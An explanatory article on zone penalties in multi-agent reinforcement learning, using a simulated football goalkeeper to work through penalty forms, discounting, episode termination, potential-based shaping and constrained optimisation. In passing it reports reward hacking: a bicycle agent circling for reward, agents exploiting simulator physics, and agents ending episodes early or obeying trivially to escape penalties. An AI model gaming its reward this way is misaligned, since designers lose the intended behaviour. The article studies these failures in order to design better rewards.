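# Keeping reinforcement learning agents in assigned zones with penalties

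## What is a zone penalty, and what is it for?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that score higher. A zone penalty is an amount the designer subtracts from the score whenever the program is outside its assigned zone. Designers use these penalties to keep programs inside the playing area of a simulated game. They can also use them to give teammates different jobs, such as keeping goal.

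Suppose five simulated footballers learn to play together from scratch. Their team gains 100 points for a goal, loses 100 for conceding one, and gains a little whenever the ball moves towards the far goal. After some training, all five run after the ball, including the player the designer intended as goalkeeper. They are hard to stop while they have the ball, but if an opponent takes it and gets past them, the goal is empty. The designer therefore draws a box in front of the goal and subtracts one point from the goalkeeper's reward for every tenth of a second it spends outside. The goalkeeper can still chase the ball upfield, but it now loses ten points a second while it does so.

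Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, observed this chasing in teams they trained on rewards of this kind. The box is invented for illustration. The closest published football systems produce goalkeepers in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Critics* (2019) describes a goalie with its own reward function, and Kim, Vecchietti and colleagues (2021), in *Two-stage training algorithm for AI robot soccer*, base part of each robot's reward on an expected position for its role.

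### The terms

An agent is a learner, and each footballer in the example is an agent. At every time step the match has a state, which includes the positions and velocities of the players and the ball. Each agent observes some or all of the state and picks an action, which is a push in some direction or, in one version of the game that Bettini and colleagues built, a turn or a kick. The policy is the learned rule the agent uses to pick actions. In practice, a neural network takes the observation and outputs a probability distribution over actions. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step. An episode is one complete run. In the example, it is a match that ends with a goal or after 500 steps of a tenth of a second each.

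Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards weighted less:

$$v_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. The choice of $\gamma$ matters a lot for a goalkeeper. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal conceded ten seconds from now (100 steps) counts for about 37 points instead of 100. With 0.999, it counts for about 90. Under heavy discounting, leaving the goal empty barely lowers the goalkeeper's return from running upfield if an opponent won't reach the goal until much later.

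A zone penalty of size $c$ changes the reward from $r_t$ to $r_t - c$ at every step when the agent is outside its zone. Inside the zone, the reward is unchanged.

Training several agents together is more complicated because each agent is part of the others' environment, which changes as their policies change. The designer also has to decide how to distribute rewards among the agents. Under a team reward, every player receives the same amount, so a goalkeeper that makes a save receives as much as a teammate at the other end of the pitch. An individual reward can differ between players, and a penalty that applies only to the goalkeeper is one example.

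The choice of training opponents also matters. Bettini and colleagues wrote their opponents' behaviour by hand and made them stronger in stages. Many other projects use self-play, training a team against current or earlier copies of itself. Kim and colleagues update the opposing team after a set number of episodes, so that it is neither too strong to learn from nor too weak to punish mistakes. With self-play, a team that leaves its goal empty should eventually concede goals as a result, since its opponents are also learning to score.

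Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. In a bicycle-riding experiment from 1998, the researchers rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles near the starting point, because part of every lap counted as progress. OpenAI writes that it is "quite often the case" that its simulated agents find an unintended way to exploit the environment or its physics. A zone penalty is part of the reward, so agents can exploit it too, as when a goalkeeper avoids the penalty by standing motionless in a corner of its box.

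### Why everyone chases the ball

Bettini and colleagues attribute the crowding around the ball to the reward. Goals are rare, but the team is rewarded at every step for moving the ball forward. It gains ten times the distance by which the ball has come closer to the opponents' goal, and loses reward by the same formula when the ball moves back. Each player individually can gain reward fastest by going to the ball, so they all go there, much as human beginners do without a coach.

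A shared policy makes this worse. To speed up learning, designers often train one network on the experience of all the players and use it to control each of them. Two players with the same observation then act alike. Unless the players' observations distinguish them, any change to the network that keeps one player back to defend also keeps back the other four, and the team does not score. That makes it hard for training to arrive, by small improvements, at four players who attack and one who defends.

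Separate networks alone do not solve the problem, because the reward still doesn't identify one player as the defender. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), each player gets +1 if its team wins and -1 if it loses, and the rewards stay the same if two teammates trade places. Bettini and colleagues describe a game of tag that gives some evidence that separate networks are not enough. Two chasers shared a reward of 1 for every step on which they touched an evader. With separate policies and no further constraint, both took the shortest path to the evader, and they earned only slightly more than chasers with identical policies. When the researchers forced the chasers' action choices to differ by a fixed average amount, one chaser began to cut off escape routes while the other pursued, and the reward almost doubled.

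Agents with the same reward, or even the same policy, do not always clump, because agents in different places observe different things and can act on the difference. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) found in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* that agents sharing one policy divided their labour in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Agents can also spread out with further training. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) tracks how often two teammates in simulated football are at least five metres apart. The figure drops early in training, when both players hog the ball, and rises later as they learn more useful things to do.

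Having every player chase the ball works fairly well, which is part of the reason training settles on it. Five players around the ball can push it a long way. On a scale where 1 means scoring in every match and -1 means conceding in every match, Bettini and colleagues' five-a-side teams with identical policies averaged 0.75 in the version without kicking, against roughly 1 for teams with a controlled amount of difference between players. The best team of each type did about equally well against the hand-written opponents. The weakness of identical policies showed when the researchers played those two teams against each other 10,000 times. The team with differing policies won 50.6 per cent of the matches and spent more of the time in its opponents' half. The margin depends on one simulator and a few training runs, but the failure behind it is easy to recognise, because when everyone is around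 the ball, no player is left to receive a pass or cover behind.

A role is a stable difference between what one agent in a team does and what its teammates do. When Bettini and colleagues required their players to differ, one became a goalkeeper without being assigned a zone or told to keep goal, so a penalty is not the only way to produce a goalkeeper. But their method doesn't determine which agent becomes the goalkeeper. It was agent 3 in one of the teams they illustrate and agent 5 in another. A designer may need to choose the agent in advance. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, for example, goalkeepers, defenders and forwards have different masses and top speeds, so the agent in goal should be the one with the goalkeeper's body. A games studio has a further reason to assign roles in advance, since its customers expect a goalkeeper to behave like one. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic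 Football Simulation* (2025) describes a goalkeeper trained for the commercial game EA SPORTS FC 25, with the aim of authentic rather than superhuman play.

### The arena boundary and the role zone

A designer can apply a zone penalty at the arena boundary or at the edge of a role zone. The arena boundary encloses the space meant for all agents, while a role zone is a region assigned to one agent or one kind of agent, such as the goalkeeper's box. The two penalties may look nearly identical in code, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. An arena penalty applies to every agent alike and is meant to keep the game inside the part of the simulation built for it. A role-zone penalty is meant to make agents behave differently from their teammates, which an arena penalty gives them no reason to do.

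The best documented cases are penalties for leaving the arena. In the hide-and-seek game, Baker and colleagues gave any agent a reward of -10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square, compared with the ordinary reward of 1 or -1 for hiding or seeking. They said this was to confine behaviour to a reasonable space. *Diversity is Strength* (2023), which describes agents for a full game of simulated football, lists a reward of -0.001 for "out of bounds" and 1 for a goal. This penalty also applies to the edge of the pitch, not to any player's own area.

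Some position-based rewards serve neither purpose. To prevent own goals, *Deep Q-Network for AI Soccer* (2022) gives each robot a reward of -10 when it is near its own goal, even though a goalkeeper belongs there.

Evidence about arena boundaries therefore applies to role zones only by analogy. In both cases, an agent loses reward for being in certain places and learns to weigh that loss against whatever it can gain there. Three differences limit the analogy.

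The first concerns exits. The designer doesn't want an agent to do anything outside the arena, so a very large penalty for leaving it is less likely to suppress useful behavior. But a goalkeeper should sometimes leave its box, for example to reach a loose ball before a striker does. A penalty that works well at the edge of the arena could discourage these useful exits if it were applied at the edge of the box.

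Other agents also respond to a role zone. Teammates can learn to leave the defending to a goalkeeper that stays in its zone, and opponents can learn to attack from places the goalkeeper won't go. An arena boundary restricts every agent equally, so neither side can exploit it in this way.

Finally, a role zone requires the policy to distinguish the agent assigned the zone from the others. This matters in practice when all the agents share a network. In a foraging task with four corridors, Bettini and colleagues found that agents with identical policies could learn several behaviours once each agent's observation included its own number. The humanoid footballers of 2021 do not observe their player number. If a designer penalised only player 1 in a system like that, and nothing else in the observations identified player 1, the penalty would affect the shared network as if it were applied to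 a random player. It might make the whole team slightly more reluctant to leave the box without producing a goalkeeper.

### A penalty and a wall

A zone penalty takes points from an agent that crosses a line but, unlike a wall, does not stop it from crossing. In the formal description of a game, a wall is part of the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agents' actions. An agent that pushes against the wall stays on the same side. A zone penalty is part of the reward function, which gives the points, and leaves movement unchanged. Hide-and-seek had both, with immovable walls and rooms inside the arena and only the penalty of 10 at its outer edge.

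An agent can therefore leave its zone even when the zone penalty is working exactly as specified. If leaving the box adds 30 points to the goalkeeper's return before penalties, and the penalties for the trip total 20, leaving is the better policy. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. A designer who wants the goalkeeper to come out for the occasional loose ball has reason to prefer a penalty to a hard constraint, but one who needs a robot to stay off a stretch of floor where people are working does not.

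A wall also works from the first step of the first episode, while a penalty takes effect gradually, as the agent leaves the zone, loses reward, and learns to leave less often. Once the designer stops updating the policy, the wall still blocks the agent, but further deductions no longer change its behavior. The agent then stays in the zone only as far as it learned to during training, and it may not do so in situations unlike those it trained in.

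## How does a zone penalty change what an agent finds worth doing?

Written as a formula, the simplest zone penalty replaces the task reward $r_t$ with

$$r'_t = r_t - c \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{outside}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\text{outside}]$ is an indicator that equals 1 when the agent is outside its zone and 0 when it is inside, and $c$ is the weight. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula of this kind for a simulated character that has to reach a goal while keeping off lava. They subtract a fixed weight for every step it spends on the lava. Some methods adjust the weight during training, but the effect on the agent's choices is easiest to see when it is fixed.

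### Four forms of the charge

A flat penalty, as in the formula, subtracts $c$ from the agent's reward for every step outside the zone. An agent that is already outside has a reason to return, because it avoids a penalty of $c$ for each step sooner it gets back. But the penalty is the same one metre from the boundary as it is twenty metres away, so moving closer doesn't reduce it until the agent crosses back. The agent has to return to the zone several times before it can learn that returning stops the penalties. Early in training, when its movements are close to random, an agent that starts far outside may rarely get back.

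A flat penalty for each step outside the zone can favour staying out. Suppose a goalkeeper is 40 steps from its box and 20 steps from a shot that would end the match. It would incur 40 more penalties by turning back but only 20 by carrying on.

The designer can make the penalty grow with distance from the zone. Each step back toward the zone then reduces the next penalty, so the agent gets useful information from a single step, even if it has never found the zone's boundary. This kind of penalty also punishes long trips disproportionately. If a goalkeeper runs straight out of its zone for five steps and straight back, and each step's penalty is one unit per step of distance, the total is 25 units. If it runs out for 50 steps and back, the trip is ten times as long, but the total penalty is 2,500 units, a hundred times as large.

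A one-time penalty for leaving its zone can deter an agent from leaving. Once the agent has left, its best course is the same as if there were no penalty, so the penalty gives it no reason to return. If the penalty applies every time the agent leaves, it even gives the agent a reason to stay out, because going back means another penalty on the next trip. For a goalkeeper that is likely to be needed upfield several times in a match, the best plan may be to leave once and stay out.

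Finally, the designer can end the episode when the agent crosses. An agent trained this way gets no practice at being outside, so it won't have learned to walk back if an opponent shoves it over the line in a real match. *CaT* (2024), which describes a training method for legged robots, raises the same objection to ending the episode at every violation. Its method ends the episode only with some probability, which rises with the size of the violation, so moving back towards the limit increases the future reward the agent can expect. Ending the episode in this method only stops future reward from being counted. The simulation continues, and the robot keeps gathering experience beyond the limit.

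### The break-even point

Suppose a trip outside lasts $n$ steps, and let $G$ be the amount by which the trip raises the agent's expected task return, compared with the best it could do by staying in. Under a flat charge, leaving pays when

$$G > c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

Without discounting, the right-hand side is simply $nc$.

Suppose a goalkeeper receives a reward of 1 when its team scores and a penalty of 0.001 for each step it spends outside its box. It could make a 100-step run upfield, at the end of which the team either scores or doesn't. Without discounting, the penalties total 0.1, so the run is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a goal by more than 10 percentage points. If the chance is 20 per cent without the run, the goalkeeper should go if running raises it to 35 per cent, but not if running raises it only to 25 per cent.

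With a discount factor of 0.99, the charges shrink to about 0.063. The goal shrinks more, to about 0.37, because it comes after all the charges. The run now has to raise the chance of a goal by 0.063/0.37, which is about 17 percentage points. In general, if $\Delta p$ is the change in the chance of a goal, leaving pays when

$$\Delta p > c\,\frac{\gamma^{-n}-1}{1-\gamma}$$

The table gives the break-even change, in percentage points, for larger charges and for a shorter trip.

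| Charge per step | 10 steps, no discounting | 10 steps, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 100 steps, no discounting | 100 steps, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.1 | 10 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 11 | 100 | 173 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 106 | 1,000 | 1,732 |

No run can raise the chance of scoring by more than 100 percentage points, so at a penalty of 0.01 the long run is no longer worthwhile for scoring alone. It is still worthwhile only if conceding carries a reward of -1 and the run turns a certain goal against the team into a certain goal for it, a gain of 2. At a penalty of 0.1 the long run is never worthwhile, and a ten-step dash to a loose ball only breaks even, even with a guaranteed goal and no discounting.

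The last row should worry a designer who wants a goalkeeper to leave its zone sometimes. A penalty of 0.01 mostly rules out the long run but still makes the dash worthwhile for a gain of 10 or 11 points. A penalty of 0.1 rules out both.

Whether leaving the zone is worthwhile also depends on when the gain arrives. Bettini and colleagues' footballers gain reward at every step in which the ball moves forward. If a goalkeeper can collect a steady gain this way while outside its zone, the gain and the penalty arrive together and are discounted equally, so leaving is worthwhile whenever the gain per step exceeds $c$, however long the trip lasts.

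Discounting also limits how well a fixed per-step penalty can deter an agent from leaving its zone for good. *TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trains agents on the full eleven-a-side game, in which a match lasts 3,000 steps for each player. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, a player that spent the whole match outside its zone would lose 3 without discounting, the value of three goals. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty can never exceed $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.1, however long the player stays away. When the player leaves, the discounted penalty for staying out for the rest of the match is only about one and a half times the penalty for the 100-step run.

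All this assumes that the agent knows $G$. In practice it acts on an estimate, which may be badly wrong early in training, and $G$ itself changes as teammates and opponents learn. For example, a trip upfield is worth more to a goalkeeper while its teammates can't score than after they learn to, even if the penalty stays the same.

### A boundary that charges by distance

Simple tag is a small chasing game that researchers often use to test multi-agent methods. By default, three slow chasers hunt one faster prey around two obstacles for 25 steps. The prey loses 10 points each time a chaser hits it. Because the prey is faster, it could always escape by running in a straight line forever. Farama's documentation page, *Simple Tag*, says the game penalizes the prey for leaving the area so that it doesn't "run to infinity".

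The charge depends on $x$, the prey's distance from the centre along one axis:

$$b(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x < 0.9 \\ 10\,(x - 0.9) & 0.9 \le x < 1 \\ \min(e^{2x-2},\,10) & x \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

The prey loses 0.5 reward per step at $x = 0.95$, 1 at the edge of the area ($x = 1$), and about 2.72 at $x = 1.5$. The game calculates the penalty separately for the horizontal and vertical axes and adds the two, so a prey exactly in a corner loses 2 per step.

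The penalties begin before the edge, which gives the prey some warning, and rise there at a rate of 10 per unit of distance. Just past the edge, the rate drops to 2. It then increases again, passing 10 at about $x = 1.8$ and reaching about 20 near $x = 2.15$, where the penalty reaches its maximum of 10 and stays constant. A prey beyond that point on one axis gains nothing from a small step back along it, so the function loses the main advantage of a distance-based penalty where the prey is furthest away.

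The prey should cross the edge for a step or two to dodge a chaser, because it takes a penalty of only 1 or 2 to avoid a collision penalty of 10. Four steps at $x = 1.5$ add up to a penalty of nearly 11, more than that for a single collision. The boundary therefore discourages long exits but still allows brief ones, even though nothing stops the prey from running.

Farama's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag* applies the penalty only in the function that computes the prey's reward, so the chasers can leave the area without being penalized. Penalties at an arena boundary usually apply to every agent, but here only the prey needed restraining, because it can outrun the chasers. The code also places the prey at random between -1 and 1 on each axis. The prey therefore starts about 19 per cent of episodes in the strip where the penalty applies, which guarantees it some early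 experience of being penalized and of moving back in.

According to Farama's *MPE (moved to MPE2)*, simple tag and its related environments have moved from PettingZoo, a widely used library of multi-agent environments, to a separate package called MPE2, and the old import now raises an error. The boundary function is identical on the new documentation page, and Farama's *Release Notes* (2026) list no change to it up to version 1.1.1, released on 11 September 2026.

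### Ending the episode

Ending the episode when an agent leaves its zone rewards the agent if $V$, the return it expects from playing on, is negative. The agent misses all later rewards, including the negative ones, so its return from that point is zero instead of $V$. An agent with a $V$ of 0.4 therefore loses 0.4 by leaving, while an agent with a $V$ of -0.4 gains 0.4.

Suppose a match ends with the next goal, which is worth 1 to the team that scores and -1 to the team that concedes. If the goalkeeper's team has a 30 per cent chance of scoring it and a 70 per cent chance of conceding it, $V$ is -0.4, ignoring discounting. If leaving the box ends the match without a goal, the goalkeeper gets 0 by leaving, so its best move is to leave immediately. A rule meant to keep the goalkeeper in the box therefore gives it a reason to leave whenever it expects to lose.

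*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a test of how the sign of the reward changes whether an agent should end an episode early. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. If every step gives a reward of 1, the best policy is to keep going, and if every step gives −1, the best policy is to end the episode at once. The test was run on three implementations of one imitation-learning method, which learns from demonstrations instead of a reward written by the designer. Two implementations were biased towards long episodes, so they matched the expert when the reward was 1 and did worse than random behaviour when it was −1. The third was biased towards short episodes. These biases were unrelated to how well the method imitates.

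*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same problem in tasks that can end in several ways. If every reward is negative, the agent may take the quickest ending instead of the one that completes the task. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) traces the problem to the learning algorithms, which normally assign a value of zero to everything after the task ends. When all the rewards are negative, zero is better than anything the agent can get by continuing, so training leads it back to endings it has already reached, including failures.

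Zone penalties are negative rewards, and Roy and colleagues warn that penalties can lead an agent to try to end the episode as soon as possible. This matters when a designer gives the same penalty for every step outside a role zone and ends the episode at the arena boundary. Suppose a goalkeeper is 60 steps from its box and 10 steps from the touchline, with a penalty of 0.01 per step. Returning to the box incurs a total penalty of 0.6, while running off the pitch incurs 0.1. If the goalkeeper expects little reward from the rest of the match, running off the pitch gives it the higher return.

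Simple tag could produce something similar, because its prey can only lose reward. The new package has an option, off by default, that ends the episode once chasers have caught every prey at the same time. With one prey and the option on, a prey that expects to lose more than 10 over the remaining steps does better to run into a chaser.

One fix is to add a penalty for ending the episode by leaving the zone. If the penalty is $K$, the agent should stay whenever $V$ is greater than $-K$. In the match that ends with the next goal, $V$ can't fall below -1, so any $K$ above 1 is enough as long as there are no other penalties. The driving simulator MetaDrive uses this kind of penalty. By default, a car that leaves the road ends its episode with a reward of -5, compared with 10 for reaching its destination. Hitting another vehicle also gives -5, so a car that can no longer avoid doing one or the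 other gets the same final reward either way.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how large the charge must be in general. They treat a forbidden state as a trap, in which the agent stays for ever and receives $-C$ at every step. An agent may also be heading for the trap before it gets there, like a runner going too fast to stop before the line. Let $H$ be the largest number of steps that can pass between the moment when an exit becomes unavoidable and the exit itself. The most an unsafe action can earn is the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps, followed by $-C$ for ever. The least a safe action can earn, if the agent stays safe afterwards, is the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ for ever. The safe action is always better if

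$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between -1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and $H = 10$, $C$ has to exceed about 1.21. This penalty applies at every step forever, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 121. It is so large because it covers the worst case, in which the agent could otherwise earn 1 at every step. A football match in which only one goal is scored needs a much smaller penalty. The proof also assumes that each action has a predictable result, which isn't true when an opponent can push the goalkeeper.

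Another fix is to keep the reward from going negative, so that an agent always has something to lose. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a legged robot to cross obstacles, adds 0.5 for every step the robot survives and raises any negative total to zero. A survival bonus acts partly as a penalty, because the robot loses future bonuses if it fails to survive. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual bonus for staying upright from three of their simulated tasks because it would have rewarded safety indirectly.

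Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, found a less obvious version of the problem while training a four-legged robot with an arm in a simulation of the Moon. They use the graded endings from *CaT*, which multiply the robot's reward by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as a violation gets worse. This factor shrinks penalties too, so a robot that is losing reward for jerky movement, for example, loses less of it while also breaking a limit, and at the hardest setting it loses none. They therefore replace every such penalty with a reward for the opposite behaviour, and keep that reward at zero or above.

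Graded endings still leave the agent with a break-even point. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues expect a policy to keep breaking a soft limit whenever the extra reward exceeds the expected loss from an early end. That loss depends on how the match is going. If each step outside the zone has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending the episode, a 100-step trip has about a 9.5 per cent chance of ending it. A goalkeeper with an expected return of 0.8 would lose about 0.08 on average from such a trip. With an expected return of 0.2 it would lose about 0.02, and with -0.4 it would gain about 0.04. A flat penalty would reduce the return by the same amount in all three cases.

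### A charge that the agent gets back

A designer may want to nudge an agent towards its zone without changing which policy is best. Potential-based shaping does this. The designer assigns a number to every state, called its potential and written $\Phi(s)$, and each time the agent moves from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a potential-based reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks.

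For a goalkeeper, the potential could be 0 inside the box and -0.1 outside. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goalkeeper receives a penalty of 0.099 when it leaves, a reward of 0.001 for each further step it spends outside, and a reward of 0.1 when it comes back. Once it has returned, the rewards cancel the penalty, even after discounting.

The refund is exact. Over $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

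$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every term in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the goalkeeper starts and finishes in its box, where the potential is 0, the sum is zero, regardless of where it went or how long it was away. An episode that ends with the goalkeeper outside leaves part of the deposit unpaid, so the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end to keep the guarantee.

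A potential-based shaping penalty can't keep a goalkeeper in its zone if the task rewards roaming more, because the penalty cancels out over every round trip and leaves the best policy unchanged. A flat penalty reduces the reward for every trip, so it can enforce a role against the task's own incentives. However, it may also make a worse policy look best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that, unless the designer knows more about the task, differences in potential are the only additions of this kind guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The bicycle circled near its starting point because it gained reward on every lap, whereas potential-based shaping gives no net gain for completing a loop.

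Shaping can change how the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for a common family of algorithms it has the same effect as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of how much reward to expect. The goalkeeper starts training with an estimate that is 0.1 lower for being outside, and experience can correct that estimate. Ng and colleagues report that a well-chosen potential can shorten learning substantially, but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in speed for a simulated humanoid robot. It also found that the shaping terms were less sensitive to their scale than ordinary reward terms.

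Leaving $\gamma$ out of the shaping formula turns a refundable penalty into a real one. Suppose the goalkeeper loses 0.1 on leaving the zone and gets 0.1 back on returning. The agent values the refund less because it comes later. At a discount factor of 0.99, a refund after 100 steps is worth 0.037, which leaves a net penalty of 0.063. A flat penalty of 0.001 per step gives the same total, and the two schemes match for trips of any length. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used a similar mismatch, with no discounting in the shaping and a discount factor of 0.95 for most of the learning. Its results suggested that the practical effect was negligible in that case, but for a zone the mismatch brings back a real penalty.

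With several agents, there is usually no single best policy to preserve. The nearest equivalent is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping does not change the equilibria, a result that *ARMS* (2026) credits to earlier work by Devlin and Kudenko. If the goalkeeper would gain by leaving its zone while the other agents kept their policies, staying is not part of an equilibrium, and potential-based shaping can't make it part of one.

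A game can have more than one equilibrium. For example, it might be stable for all five players to chase the ball, or for four to chase while one stays back. Shaping preserves both equilibria but can influence which one the team learns. Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011), in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, tested this in a football exercise where one group of players keeps the ball and a smaller group tries to win it. They used shaping to encourage one player in the smaller group to tackle and the others to mark, while leaving each player free to abandon its role. The shaped teams settled on a stable way of playing sooner than the unshaped ones. With four players against three on a large pitch, they also ended up winning the ball faster. Devlin and colleagues caution that misleading shaping could just as well have made the team play worse.

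## How should the size of the penalty be set?

A designer can use the break-even condition to set the penalty only if they know how much the agent gains by leaving its zone. Designers rarely know that before training, so they usually guess a penalty size, train an agent, look at what it does and guess again. Roy and colleagues measured how often such guesses succeed.

### Searching for a weight

On its way to the goal, the researchers' simulated character had to stay off the lava 99 per cent of the time, look at a marker at least 90 per cent of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. The researchers tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for three million steps on every combination.

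With the marker requirement alone, all seven agents obeyed, and many of those with weights between 0.1 and 2 were also good at reaching the goal. With the marker and lava requirements together, only two of the 49 agents both obeyed and performed well, one with weights of 0.1 and 2 and the other with weights of 0.25 and 1. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents did both.

Some of this decline would occur even if the requirements didn't affect one another. If three of the seven weights worked for each requirement, 9 of 49 pairs and 27 of 343 triples would work. The actual results were worse because the requirements do interact. Lava lies in the way of the goal, so a low penalty weight leaves the character running across it and a high one distracts it from the goal. Each penalty also changes the effect of the others. A character that loses reward at every step for not looking at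 the marker has a reason to finish quickly, and the quickest route may cross the lava.

The search may make fixed weights look somewhat worse than they are. A successful combination could lie between the seven values, and some of the 343 agents might have succeeded with more than three million steps of training.

A designer with one goalkeeper and one box needs to find only one weight, and seven training runs may be practical. But the search with one requirement used the marker, which barely interferes with reaching the goal. A goalkeeper's box is more like the lava, because the reward for moving the ball forward draws the goalkeeper out of it.

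### Stating a limit instead of a weight

A designer often finds it easier to say how much time outside is acceptable than to say what each step outside should cost. A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer do that. It is a learning problem with two separate scores, a reward and a cost. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost under a limit $d$:

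$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R$ is its expected return and $J_C$ is its expected total cost.

The total cost can be hard to interpret. Roy and colleagues point out that *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) first had to train agents without constraints to find the normal range of costs. Their own method avoids this step by using an indicator cost, whose average is the fraction of steps on which the agent does the unwanted thing. A limit of 1 per cent of steps outside the zone is then written as $d = 0.01$.

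Most methods solve the problem by turning it back into one with a penalty. They combine the two scores into

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For any given $\lambda$, the agent trains on the reward $r_t - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{outside}]$, which is an ordinary flat zone penalty with a weight of $\lambda$. The difference is that the training program keeps changing the weight. After each batch of experience, it measures the fraction of time the agent spent outside and applies the rule

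$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

where $\beta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it keeps to it, but it can't go below zero, where it would start to reward leaving.

Suppose a goalkeeper has a limit of 1 per cent, the multiplier starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1.

| Batch | Time outside | Change in $\lambda$ | New $\lambda$ |
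|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.1 × (0.41 − 0.01) = +0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.1 × (0.21 − 0.01) = +0.020 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.1 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.001 | 0.059 |

After two batches the penalty is large enough to keep the goalkeeper in its zone. It may also be too large, because at 0.06 a ten-step dash for a loose ball is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a goal by about 60 percentage points. The multiplier also falls slowly. With a limit of 1 per cent, it can rise by up to 0.099 in one update but fall by only 0.001, so getting back to 0.01 takes about 50 batches in which the goalkeeper never leaves its zone. Under this rule, a strict limit therefore tends to make the agent too cautious for long periods. Roy and colleagues use an optimiser that rescales the steps, so their multipliers don't follow this arithmetic exactly.

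The limit also makes the requirement easier to check, because a designer can measure whether the goalkeeper spends less than 1 per cent of its time outside its zone. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that lowering a penalty weight relaxes a requirement just as surely as raising a limit does, but can look like routine tuning. They accept that a penalty may be more suitable for a soft preference. A designer who only wants the goalkeeper to stay roughly in its zone has that kind of preference.

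### Results with adjustable weights

Roy and colleagues first tested their method with one requirement at a time. Each time, the agent learned to reach the goal and meet the requirement within three million steps, although avoiding lava made the task much harder to learn. They then imposed five requirements at once, adding a speed limit and a limit on time off the ground. After ten million steps, the agent met the requirements but failed completely to reach the goal. It had settled into a trivial way of obeying, and it could hardly learn a better behavior without breaking some requirement along the way.

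To solve this, the researchers also required the agent to reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes, with a multiplier that rose while it fell short. The agent then met all five requirements and reached the goal. It learned faster still when the researchers also used the success multiplier as the weight on the main reward, which gives the agent credit for getting closer to the goal as well as for reaching it. The same approach worked with four requirements on a much larger map with buildings, tunnels and uneven ground, though it took up to 50 million steps.

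A run takes ten million steps, whereas the 343-agent search took roughly one billion and found nothing, even with only three requirements. The designer still has to make some choices, including the step size and the required success rate. For a goalkeeper, the success requirement might be a maximum share of matches in which its team concedes. Without such a requirement, the goalkeeper could satisfy the limit perfectly by standing in the box for the whole match.

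Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested a case closer to a role zone, in which the reward encourages the agent to leave the permitted region. In their circle tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay in a strip narrower than the circle. For the four-legged robot, called Ant, the circle has a radius of 10 and the strip extends 3 units to either side of the centre. There are no walls, so only the cost discourages the robot from leaving the strip. The best permitted path runs along the edges of the strip instead of around the whole circle.

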